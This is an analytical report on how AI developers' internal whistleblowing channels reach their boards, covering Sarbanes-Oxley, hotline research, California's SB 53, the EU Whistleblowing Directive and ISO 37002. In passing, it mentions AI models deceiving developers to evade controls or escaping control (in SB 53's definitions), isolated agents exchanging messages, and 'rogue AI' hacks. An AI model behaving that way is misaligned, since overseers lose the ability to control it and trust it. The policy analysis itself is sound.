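In January 2024 SPEEA, the union that represents Boeing's engineers, proposed a joint reporting programme with the company and the FAA, which would have let the union and the regulator see reports alongside management. In April, SPEEA (2024) complained that Boeing had not engaged meaningfully on the proposal. The union was in dispute with Boeing and therefore not neutral, but the expert panel also recommended such programmes for every Boeing site. Another union already had one in Washington state.

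### Section 301 and complaints about accounting

Throughout these years Boeing, as a listed company, had to give its staff a route for one kind of complaint, about accounting or auditing. The requirement comes from Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The audit committee of every listed company must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to submit concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters" confidentially and anonymously.

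Section 301 does not cover product safety, so Boeing's Audit Committee could comply with it in full without ever reading a complaint about an aircraft. Anthropic has had to comply with the section since its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. If an accountant there thinks the company has recorded a bill for computing power in the wrong quarter, federal law guarantees a way to report this under procedures that independent directors control, but it gives no such guarantee to a researcher who thinks the company did too little to test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon.

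Section 301 also binds Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. It would apply to xAI only through SpaceX, and only while SpaceX's shares are listed. OpenAI was not listed when it wrote its current reporting policy in January 2026, so what its Audit Committee hears from staff depends on that policy.

Even for accounting complaints, the law puts the audit committee in charge of the procedures but doesn't require a director to open each report. Alphabet's rule that its Audit Committee must receive all relevant accounting complaints is therefore stricter than the law. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) explains that hotline reports usually go to whichever department seems best placed to deal with them, such as internal audit, human resources or the general counsel.

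The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) recounts how an accounting complaint to a hotline at Chemours, a chemical company, led to the departure of both the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The matter involved measures that determined their bonuses. Both left even though the company later said that its review had found no material misstatement in its accounts. Outside auditors, detailed standards and a regulator help directors judge whether an accounting tip is right, but directors have much less to help them judge a claim that an AI evaluation was too weak.

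Most hotlines accept reports on far more subjects than the law requires. Soltes cites industry figures showing that accounting, auditing and financial reporting make up less than 2% of the reports they receive. A company could add AI safety to its hotline without building anything new, but it would need to decide which safety reports go to directors.

### Four trial enquiries to 250 companies

Soltes tested whether hotlines work as advertised. He drew a random sample of 250 companies from two indexes of large and medium-sized US firms, and sent most of them four anonymous enquiries over two months. One was about a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, which might count as a bribe. Another was about a supervisor who was holding back invoices, and the other two were about harassment and discrimination. Each enquiry asked what to do, so that staff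 at a working hotline would have a reason to reply.

Soltes also tried the phone lines and web addresses, and found that 20% of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting. Some phone lines were dead and some e-mails bounced. One company's "anonymous" address accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another, an employee told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report. The true share may be higher, since he couldn't test 19 companies that kept their contact details on internal networks.

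Once an enquiry got through, more than 90% of companies replied within two weeks, which counts against the view that hotlines exist mainly to protect the company in court. But a prompt reply doesn't show that a company would investigate a report, and the replies varied a lot. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more details, about half approved the request and half refused it.

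About 13% of the companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, for example by urging people to give their names. These companies were more likely to have several recent regulatory violations and the characteristics that predict weak financial controls. They may have been hiding something, but a company with many problems might also want names so that it can investigate quickly, and Soltes's data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Surprisingly, he also found that companies with stronger predicted controls were more likely to have a broken hotline, possibly because fewer people used it and nobody noticed.

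None of the enquiries was about misconduct by a chief executive or the safety of a product. They show that a large company will generally answer a stranger about a routine problem, but trial enquiries can't easily establish whether it would deal fairly with a complaint about its chief executive.

### Busy hotlines and later lawsuits

A company that receives many reports may have a lot of misconduct, or it may have employees who expect someone to listen. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes this as the central puzzle in reading hotline statistics. The largest study of it, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic used for its anonymous channel in 2025.

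Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and government fines, and for smaller amounts, according to a summary by the anti-corruption research centre U4. In an interview published by JD Supra, Welch said that companies with active reporting systems were also more profitable. The finding on lawsuits is evidence against treating a busy hotline as a bad sign, because if reports mainly reflected how much misconduct a company had, one would expect companies with more reports to face more lawsuits.

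Getting staff to file more reports would not necessarily prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may have employees who trust management and also have less to be sued over. If so, the hotline would reflect good management, and a badly run company that copied it would gain little. Reports may also prevent lawsuits by letting managers fix problems early, and both explanations could be partly true. To separate them, researchers would need something that changed hotline use without changing anything else about the company.

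Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm because a company could avoid them either by correcting a problem or by keeping it quiet. They are an even weaker measure for AI safety, because a poor evaluation might cause no damage for years, or might cause a disaster the first time it matters. A developer's weapons tests could therefore be poor even if it has never been sued over them.

Figures on how quickly tips uncover fraud have a similar problem. Soltes cites a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which frauds uncovered by a tip had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by outside auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. Tips may well shorten frauds, but frauds that many colleagues can see are both more likely to prompt a tip and easier to detect by any method, so they would probably have ended sooner anyway.

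### How directors treat anonymous allegations

Getting a report to independent directors helps only if they take it seriously. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members judged an allegation of financial wrongdoing by senior executives and decided how much to spend investigating it. They found anonymous allegations less credible than those from a named person. They allocated less money to investigating the anonymous ones, about $24,000 compared with $40,000, according to strategy+business. The Journal of Accountancy reports similar results from a study of 84 heads and deputy heads of internal audit.

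The researchers controlled what the directors read, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between companies. But as is usual in such experiments, the directors were spending imaginary money and faced no pressure from executives. Some caution about anonymous reports is also reasonable, since they are harder to follow up.

Directors may also be reluctant to investigate because, as strategy+business notes, an energetic investigation could put their own positions at risk, for instance if it forced the company to correct its published profits. A director who had approved a model's release might be similarly reluctant to investigate a report that the tests behind it were inadequate. Independence from management does not remove this conflict, because the director would be reviewing their own decision.

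The same article cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study in which the share of frauds detected by whistleblowers fell from 21% to 16% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act also changed much else about how companies check their accounts, so the fall should not be blamed on anonymous hotlines. If auditors began to catch more frauds, for example, the whistleblowers' share would fall even if whistleblowers caught as many as before.

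Anonymity may weaken a technical safety concern less than an accusation about someone's motives. If an unsigned message claims that a team skipped four of its planned tests, a director can ask for the test records without needing to know who wrote the message. The value of a report that the chief executive misled the board in conversation depends more on who made it. OpenAI's directors needed to know that such claims came from Mira Murati because she had been in the room.

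### Who suffers retaliation

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewards people whose information leads to successful cases against companies. AIWI cites figures for 2021 showing that 75% of successful cases involved someone who had first reported inside the company. This suggests that most whistleblowers are not trying to bypass their employer. It doesn't show how often internal reporting works, though, because the figure leaves out people who had no reason to go to the SEC after their companies fixed the problem.

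AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit led by a lawyer who represents SEC whistleblowers, has therefore urged people to be very careful about using company channels.

That 95% is the share of retaliation victims who had reported internally, not the chance that an internal reporter will suffer retaliation. It would be high even if retaliation were rare, because a company can punish only someone it knows about, and it may never learn of a person who goes straight to the SEC. The figure supports the unsurprising conclusion that telling an employer exposes a person to the employer's reaction, but the risk of retaliation can't be estimated from it because it leaves out people who reported internally and suffered no harm.

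To estimate the risk, an employee would need to know how many people had used the company's channel and how many of them later lost their jobs, missed a promotion or left. They would also need the same figures for similar colleagues who had reported nothing, since some people would have left anyway.

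## California's SB 53 and the duty to inform directors every quarter

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to share certain staff reports about safety with their directors at least once a quarter. The duty comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires that the reports reach the board but leaves the procedures to management, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley puts directors in charge of the procedures for accounting complaints.

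### Which companies and employees the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. No frontier developer may retaliate against staff for a protected report, but only large ones must run an anonymous internal reporting process and inform their directors.

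Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so it can be hard to tell which ones exceed SB 53's computing threshold. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI was a large frontier developer. SpaceX bought xAI the following month, which probably made xAI a large developer too, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. Anthropic published a framework to meet SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently expected the law to apply.

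The duty to inform directors covers only reports from "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that causes injury or loss of property, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. Someone who tests models for biological weapon risks clearly qualifies as a covered employee, but a court may have to decide how broadly to read the definition. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading would also include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophes.

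Contractors don't qualify, and neither does anyone whose job is outside California employment law, such as a Google DeepMind researcher employed in London. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that early drafts had protected contractors, corporate officers and board members, until amendments in the first week of September 2025 cut the list. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets if too many people could claim protection. That is a fair worry about reports to outsiders, but a weak reason to keep contractors out of an internal channel, since internal reports disclose nothing outside the company.

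### Dangers and violations

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

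Outside this catastrophic case, staff seem to have some protection before anybody has been hurt, although the San Francisco Public Press concluded that they have none until then. The legislature used the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, to define which employees are covered. Those employees may report a danger or a violation of the law even if nobody has been hurt.

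The thresholds are a more serious problem. As the Institute for Law & AI observes, a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The definition also excludes human-directed cyberattacks, however large. An employee worried about a chatbot's effect on users' mental health would have no claim under this part of SB 53.

The researcher who complained that the biological tests were shallow has a further difficulty. Nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, and the researcher can't easily call a danger "specific" when the test that would have identified it was never done properly. A violation of the law could be easier to show. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so a company that skips a test its framework requires has broken the law. At OpenAI this might also turn a review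 into an investigation, since the company treats any breach of AI safety law as misconduct.

A company also violates SB 53 if it makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It also violates the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

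California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee who reports a violation of the law, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports a skipped test is still protected. But SB 53 does not require the company to show that engineer's report to its directors.

### Twelve weeks from an evaluator to the board

Suppose the researcher is a covered employee at a large developer that sends staff reports to its officers and directors on the first Monday of each quarter. The researcher believes in good faith that the tests breach the company's framework.

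| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company shares the previous quarter's reports |
| 11 January | The researcher files an anonymous report about the tests |
| 21 January | The company launches the model |
| 11 February | The company owes the researcher a first monthly update |
| 11 March | The company owes a second update |
| 5 April | The directors receive the report and the company's response |

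The directors would get the report 12 weeks after the researcher filed it and more than 10 weeks after the launch. By then the researcher would have had two updates on the company's investigation and response. The directors could still order better tests or withdraw the model, but it would be too late to delay the launch.

The wait could be even longer, because the law requires sharing "at least once each quarter" without specifying when in the quarter. If "quarter" means a calendar quarter, a company that shared reports on 4 January could put off the next batch until 30 June, 170 days after the researcher's report. A court might not accept that delay as good faith, and a sensible company would send directors an urgent report the same day, which the law allows.

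SB 53 also protects a covered employee who goes straight to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the report shows a qualifying danger or violation. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to step in when a company has created a danger without breaking a law.

The law less clearly protects an employee who e-mails a director. Inside the company, it covers disclosures to "a person with authority over the covered employee" or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A court could well decide that a director has authority over everyone at the company, but the legislature did not name directors. It would be harder to argue that one of Anthropic's trustees qualifies.

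### Who sees the report

Management handles a staff report before any director sees it. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't define the word or specify who should open the reports. The Institute for Law & AI warns that staff may stay silent if the channel is run by the company's own lawyers or by an executive who might be accused in a report. It also notes that the law doesn't stop a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report. The writer is easier to identify if only covered employees can use the channel, because few people could have written the report.

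Lawyers also differ over what the directors must receive. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that they must share "summaries" of disclosures and responses, but the statute requires them to share "the disclosures and responses", which more naturally means the reports themselves. A company that followed the firm's reading could reduce the researcher's two pages on missing techniques to a line about "evaluation concerns", leaving its directors little better informed than Boeing's directors were by their chart of complaints.

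Officers receive the reports as well, so the chief executive normally reads whatever the directors read. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share it "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director", according to FindLaw's copy of the section. The company can therefore withhold the report from the accused person, but the clause doesn't require it to. The accused person's subordinates may still receive the report, and may even be investigating it. If Mira Murati had accused Sam Altman through such a channel, the other directors would have been entitled to her report, but so would any officers who answered to him.

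Like Anthropic's rule on complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer, the exception may not apply if the employee doesn't name the person responsible.

It is also unclear which directors must be informed when a company has more than one board, because the law refers only to the directors "of the large frontier developer". At OpenAI those are presumably the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), but the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, should see the reports anyway, because OpenAI promised California that the committee's chair would receive whatever regularly goes to the PBC's board. Anthropic's trustees have no similar guarantee. Google might satisfy the duty by informing only the directors of the subsidiary that trains the models, who may all be managers, in which case Alphabet's independent directors would not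 receive the reports.

### The case for the quarterly duty

Since the start of 2026, an executive at a large developer who keeps a researcher's warning from the board breaks the law if the warning came from a covered employee through the required process and met SB 53's tests. Before then, withholding it was usually legal. OpenAI's Compliance team can still decide whether a concern is serious enough to take to a committee immediately, but it can no longer keep the concern from directors permanently. The duty has no exception for reports that management considers trivial or has found unsubstantiated.

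The directors also see how the company responded. Reading the responses together can show a director a pattern worth questioning that might not be apparent from a single response, such as the same team dismissing four complaints in a year with nearly the same paragraph. The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly update the most important feature of the internal channel, partly because it lets the board oversee the channel itself.

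SB 53 does not require directors to discuss the reports they receive or decide anything in response. They could file the reports unread, though a record of having received them would weaken the directors' defence if stockholders sued them in Delaware. A duty to vote on each report might have been worse, since directors without technical staff would probably have routinely approved management's answers.

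### Retaliation and the burden of proof

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A similar question about OpenAI's dismissals remains unresolved, and in a case under SB 53 the company would have to answer it with evidence. The law might not have helped Mikita Balesni, because the work he described was about an agreement between companies and he had not reported a danger or a violation.

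A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the effect on colleagues who might be afraid to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order. An order in the first few weeks could be worth more to someone with unvested shares than damages three years later.

Under SB 53, an employee may use the anonymous channel on a good-faith belief, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who reports in good faith but with little evidence may therefore have no claim under the law if the company identifies and retaliates against them.

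A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that penalty does not cover a failure to inform directors. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine for violating the whistleblower protections at $10,000. According to the National Law Review, employees can sue over the whistleblower provisions, while only the attorney general can enforce the transparency rules. But an employee would struggle to discover that the directors had never seen a report, because the monthly update has to cover only the investigation and the company's actions. Including the date directors received the report in each update would fix this.

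### Compliance and enforcement so far

Developers have published little about how they carry out the quarterly duty. Anthropic updates its directors quarterly on possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which fits the law's timetable. But SB 53 also covers breaches of the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, so if Anthropic is a large frontier developer, its internal process must also accept reports of those breaches. At OpenAI, a covered employee whose concern meets SB 53's tests is entitled to monthly updates. This applies even if Compliance classes the concern as a safety concern, for which OpenAI's policy sets no deadline.

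Public disputes over the law have mostly been about its transparency rules. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An employee who noticed the omission could have reported it as a violation without having to show any danger.

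SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. An employee who had foreseen the break-in might therefore have had trouble claiming that it was a catastrophic risk.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out his allegation that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegation does not concern the handling of staff reports, but evidence in the case could reveal what employees reported that summer and when directors heard about it.

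From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymised information each year about the reports that covered employees make to the state. This information will not include reports made only within a company, so it cannot show whether the internal channels work.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, and METR (2026) describes them as broadly similar to California's law. But the San Francisco Public Press reported that, for whistleblowing, New York would rely on its existing statute, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. That is a lower threshold than the 50 deaths in California's law, but the New York statute gives directors no right to see the reports. Illinois protects covered employees who report to a manager, a colleague with authority to act, or state and federal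 authorities. It is unclear whether Illinois also adopted California's duty to inform directors every quarter.

In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer these proposals to SB 53 because the proposals would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, made inside or outside the company, even if the dangers were not catastrophic. A researcher could then tell a manager about a weak test without first estimating how many deaths might result. But the proposals protect the person who reports, and Sayidali and colleagues mention no duty to pass the report on to directors.

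A federal law could also remove California's duty to inform directors, since SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, took its proposals for audits and transparency reports from a broader package (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Transformer reported that by early December the revised FRONTIER Act and the other leading proposals would have left stronger state laws in place, and that none had passed.

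## The EU Whistleblowing Directive and ISO 37002

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblowing Directive, requires companies to set up internal reporting channels and protects people who report breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so an employee in Paris relies on the French law. ISO 37002, an international standard from 2021, gives companies voluntary guidance on running a reporting system.

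### Who must have a channel and who can use it

A private company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. Member states can extend this duty to smaller companies whose work is risky, especially for the environment or public health. They could perhaps extend it to small AI laboratories, since a laboratory's headcount has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

The channel must accept reports from the company's own workers, but the company can decide whether to open it to contractors, former staff and shareholders. Protection against retaliation extends further, to contractors' staff, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might be punished for someone else's report. A contractor who ran a weak safety test might therefore be unable to use the company's channel, but could report to a public authority with full legal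 protection. California's SB 53 doesn't cover contractors.

Whether the directive protects someone depends more on which law governs their employment than on their job title. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive for the Future of Life Institute, explain that it must be EU law, whatever the person's citizenship. Somebody in Boston on an Irish employment contract would qualify. A Google DeepMind researcher hired in London normally would not, because the UK has left the EU, and neither would a typical OpenAI or Anthropic researcher in San Francisco.

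The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers, such as product safety, public health or data protection. The reporter can be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They can also report a breach that is "very likely to occur", an attempt to hide a breach, or conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. A report that a launch merely seems unwise would fit OpenAI's safety category but would not qualify under the directive.

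### Deadlines, names and anonymous reports

Each company must designate "an impartial person or department" to follow up on reports. The same person or department may also receive them, and the company may hire an outside firm to run the channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why.

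Suppose the researcher with the shallow biological tests works for a developer in Paris and files a report on 11 January 2027, ten days before the launch. The company has until 18 January to acknowledge it and, if it uses all of that time, until 18 April to give feedback. By then the model will have been on sale for more than 12 weeks. The directive asks for feedback within a "reasonable" time of no more than three months, so the researcher could argue that an answer after the launch came too late. But the directive sets no earlier fixed deadline for feedback. OpenAI aims to give an update on misconduct reports within 30 days, much sooner than the law requires.

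Under the Directive, only staff authorised to receive or follow up on reports may learn who the reporter is, or any detail that would let somebody work it out, unless the reporter explicitly agrees or a national investigation or court case requires disclosure. This is probably why OpenAI's promise to ask before sharing a reporter's identity appears only in the EU appendix to its policy.

Strict confidentiality can also keep a report from the board. A detailed complaint about the biological tests could reveal which researcher wrote it, so the compliance team might need that person's consent before sending the full text to a committee of directors. Without consent, the directors might get a version with the most useful details removed. A company could avoid this by asking for consent when the report arrives, or by making a director one of the people responsible for following up.

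The directive lets each EU member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected if the report met the directive's other conditions. In a country that doesn't require companies to act on anonymous reports, an employee may therefore be protected from retaliation for a report the company was allowed to ignore.

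### How breaches of the AI Act came within the directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* includes the accompanying recital, which states that whistleblowers who report such infringements deserve protection under EU law. Article 87 takes its starting date from the act's general timetable. The original text, in Springflod's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, made the act apply from 2 August 2026 with a few exceptions, none of which concerned Article 87.

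The European Union amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, less than a month before that date. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. It did not change Article 87 or the general starting date, so whistleblower protection began on schedule. But employees have fewer breaches to report until the postponed requirements apply.

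The postponement affects staff at the leading developers less, because the act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a general-purpose model with systemic risk has weaker protection against cyberattacks than Article 55 requires.

The shallow biological tests are a harder case. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts the model on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Ten days before the launch, the company could argue that the act does not yet apply to its testing. The researcher's best answer is that the directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur. If selling the model based on those tests would breach the act, and the launch is already scheduled, the researcher should be able to report the problem before the launch.

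That argument fails if the company never plans to sell the model. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. An employee who noticed in May 2026 that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages could not have been sure of being covered, even with a European contract and the AI Act fully in force. Data protection or network security rules might have offered another basis for a report, but the employee would have needed a lawyer to find it.

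### Going straight to an authority

Member states must encourage people to report internally first when the company can deal with the problem and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but they cannot require it. Anyone the directive covers can go directly to a national authority, without telling the company or waiting for it to finish an investigation.

Reports about the AI Act can also go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 it launched a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies it oversees. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. Members of the public have a separate form and must identify themselves, according to the Commission's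 *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

| | Company's channel | National authority | AI Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 7 days | 7 days | 7 working days |
| Feedback | 3 months after acknowledgement | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |
| Anonymous reports | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Accepted |

The AI Office has also promised to tell reporters within 14 working days whether the case falls within its powers, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August 2026, people who used the tool to report breaches of the AI Act had no automatic protection from retaliation and had to rely mostly on the tool's confidentiality. Now the directive treats a report to a relevant EU office the same way as a report to a national authority.

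The July amendments made the tool more useful because they put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. Officials inspecting such a developer can enter the premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. A report from one employee might therefore lead officials to question colleagues who would not have complained.

The directive protects public disclosure only in certain cases. One is when the person has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Another is when the person reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example through irreversible damage. Someone with evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon might well fall into the second case. But Koivula and Koch warn that national laws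 on public disclosure differ and often treat it as a last resort.

A private message to an outside evaluator such as METR seems to fit none of these categories, since METR is not a public authority and the message doesn't put anything in the public domain. The dismissed OpenAI researchers would probably have had no clearer protection for such contacts in Europe than in California.

### Who has to prove retaliation

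The directive forbids many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, ostracism, bad references, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist. Its most valuable rule for employees shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Once a person shows in court that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to what the company did, which is difficult for someone who no longer has access to the company's e-mails.

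Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning after sending directors a security memo. A researcher with a European contract who sent a similar memo today might be reporting a breach of the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. The directive lists reprimands, such as this kind of warning, as a form of retaliation, and if the report qualified for protection, the company would have to justify the warning.

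The dismissal would be less straightforward, because OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of a leak. An employer can defeat the presumption by proving that a leak was genuine, but the directive has no explicit test for cases where the leak was real and the earlier report made the punishment harsher. A national court would have to decide whether grounds that would normally have led to a warning justified a dismissal.

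Employment contracts and arbitration agreements cannot waive rights under the directive. Employers also cannot use a confidentiality clause to bring a claim against someone who makes a protected report, if that person had reasonable grounds to think the information was necessary to reveal a breach. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

These rights depend on the national laws that implement them, and many of those laws missed the December 2021 deadline. *EU Court Fines Five Countries for Lacking Whistleblower Protection* (Meijer, 2025) reports that the EU's Court of Justice fined five countries in March 2025 for failing to adopt the rules. All 27 member states had passed legislation by April 2026, but the Whistleblowing International Network judged in its *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026) that none fully complied and that nobody had yet taken enforcement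 action over the content of the laws. The EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee, which visited five countries, was somewhat more positive. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* credits the directive with clearer law and stronger channels, but also finds major gaps in practice.

The rules may change again. The Commission was due to finish evaluating the directive by the end of 2026, according to EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*. Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* explains that campaigners fear a revision would weaken the directive, because the EU is trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business.

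### A hotline run from the United States

Under the directive, each European subsidiary with 50 or more workers must have its own reporting channel. The European Commission (2021) insisted on this in a letter replying to people who wanted to keep whistleblowing centralised, writing that the directive "leaves no room for interpretation" on the point. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California, therefore could not rely only on a central compliance team there for a subsidiary of that size, even though sending every report to one team would be simplest.

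A parent company can also run a central hotline, and workers choose which to use. Workers who choose the parent's hotline keep the directive's protection, according to the European Commission's *Minutes 6th Expert Group meeting 21 11 2021* (2021).

How much headquarters may do with a local report depends on the subsidiary's size. A subsidiary with 50 to 249 workers can use the parent company's investigators if it tells whistleblowers that headquarters may see their reports and lets them refuse. It must still give feedback and take any other action itself. A subsidiary with 250 or more workers does not have this option. If it receives a report about a problem it has no power to fix, the Commission would let it ask the whistleblower's permission to pass the facts to the group company that can fix it.

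An employee in a 300-person Dublin office might learn that colleagues in San Francisco barely tested a model for biological weapon risks. The directive covers breaches at another organisation that the employee deals with through work, so the Dublin channel could accept the report. But nobody in Dublin can delay the launch. The local recipient would have to ask for permission to forward the report to California, where a compliance officer would probably open it and decide whether a director should see it. The rule was meant to bring the channel closer to employees, but in this case it adds a step between the employee and the parent's board, so the central hotline would be quicker.

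The Commission defended local channels on the ground that potential whistleblowers often hadn't known where or how to report. Morrison Foerster's *The European Commission Expert Group’s Requirement for Local Hotlines May Undermine Whistleblower* objected that a central hotline can be just as accessible. The people who had written to the Commission also worried that managers in a small subsidiary would quickly recognise the reporter. These objections are reasonable, and they are stronger for AI safety than for a bribe paid by a local sales team, because companies usually make the important decisions about a model at headquarters. The case for a local channel is better when the complaint is about the chief executive, because staff may find it easier to trust an impartial recipient in Dublin than a team that works near the chief executive's office.

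The Commission's letter is an interpretation, but only the Court of Justice can give a final one. A company also has to check the law of each country where it has a subsidiary and follow EU data protection rules when it sends a reporter's name to the United States.

### What ISO 37002 recommends

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems*, in 2021. The standard gives guidelines for organisations of any size or type. ISO confirmed it on 30 July 2026, so the 2021 edition is still current.

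A company can adopt the ISO 37002 guidelines but cannot be certified as following them. *Your whistleblowing programme vs best-practice standards*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Speeki, explains that accredited bodies do not certify ISO guidelines. If an AI developer said its hotline followed ISO 37002, outsiders would have to take its word for it or ask to see an independent review.

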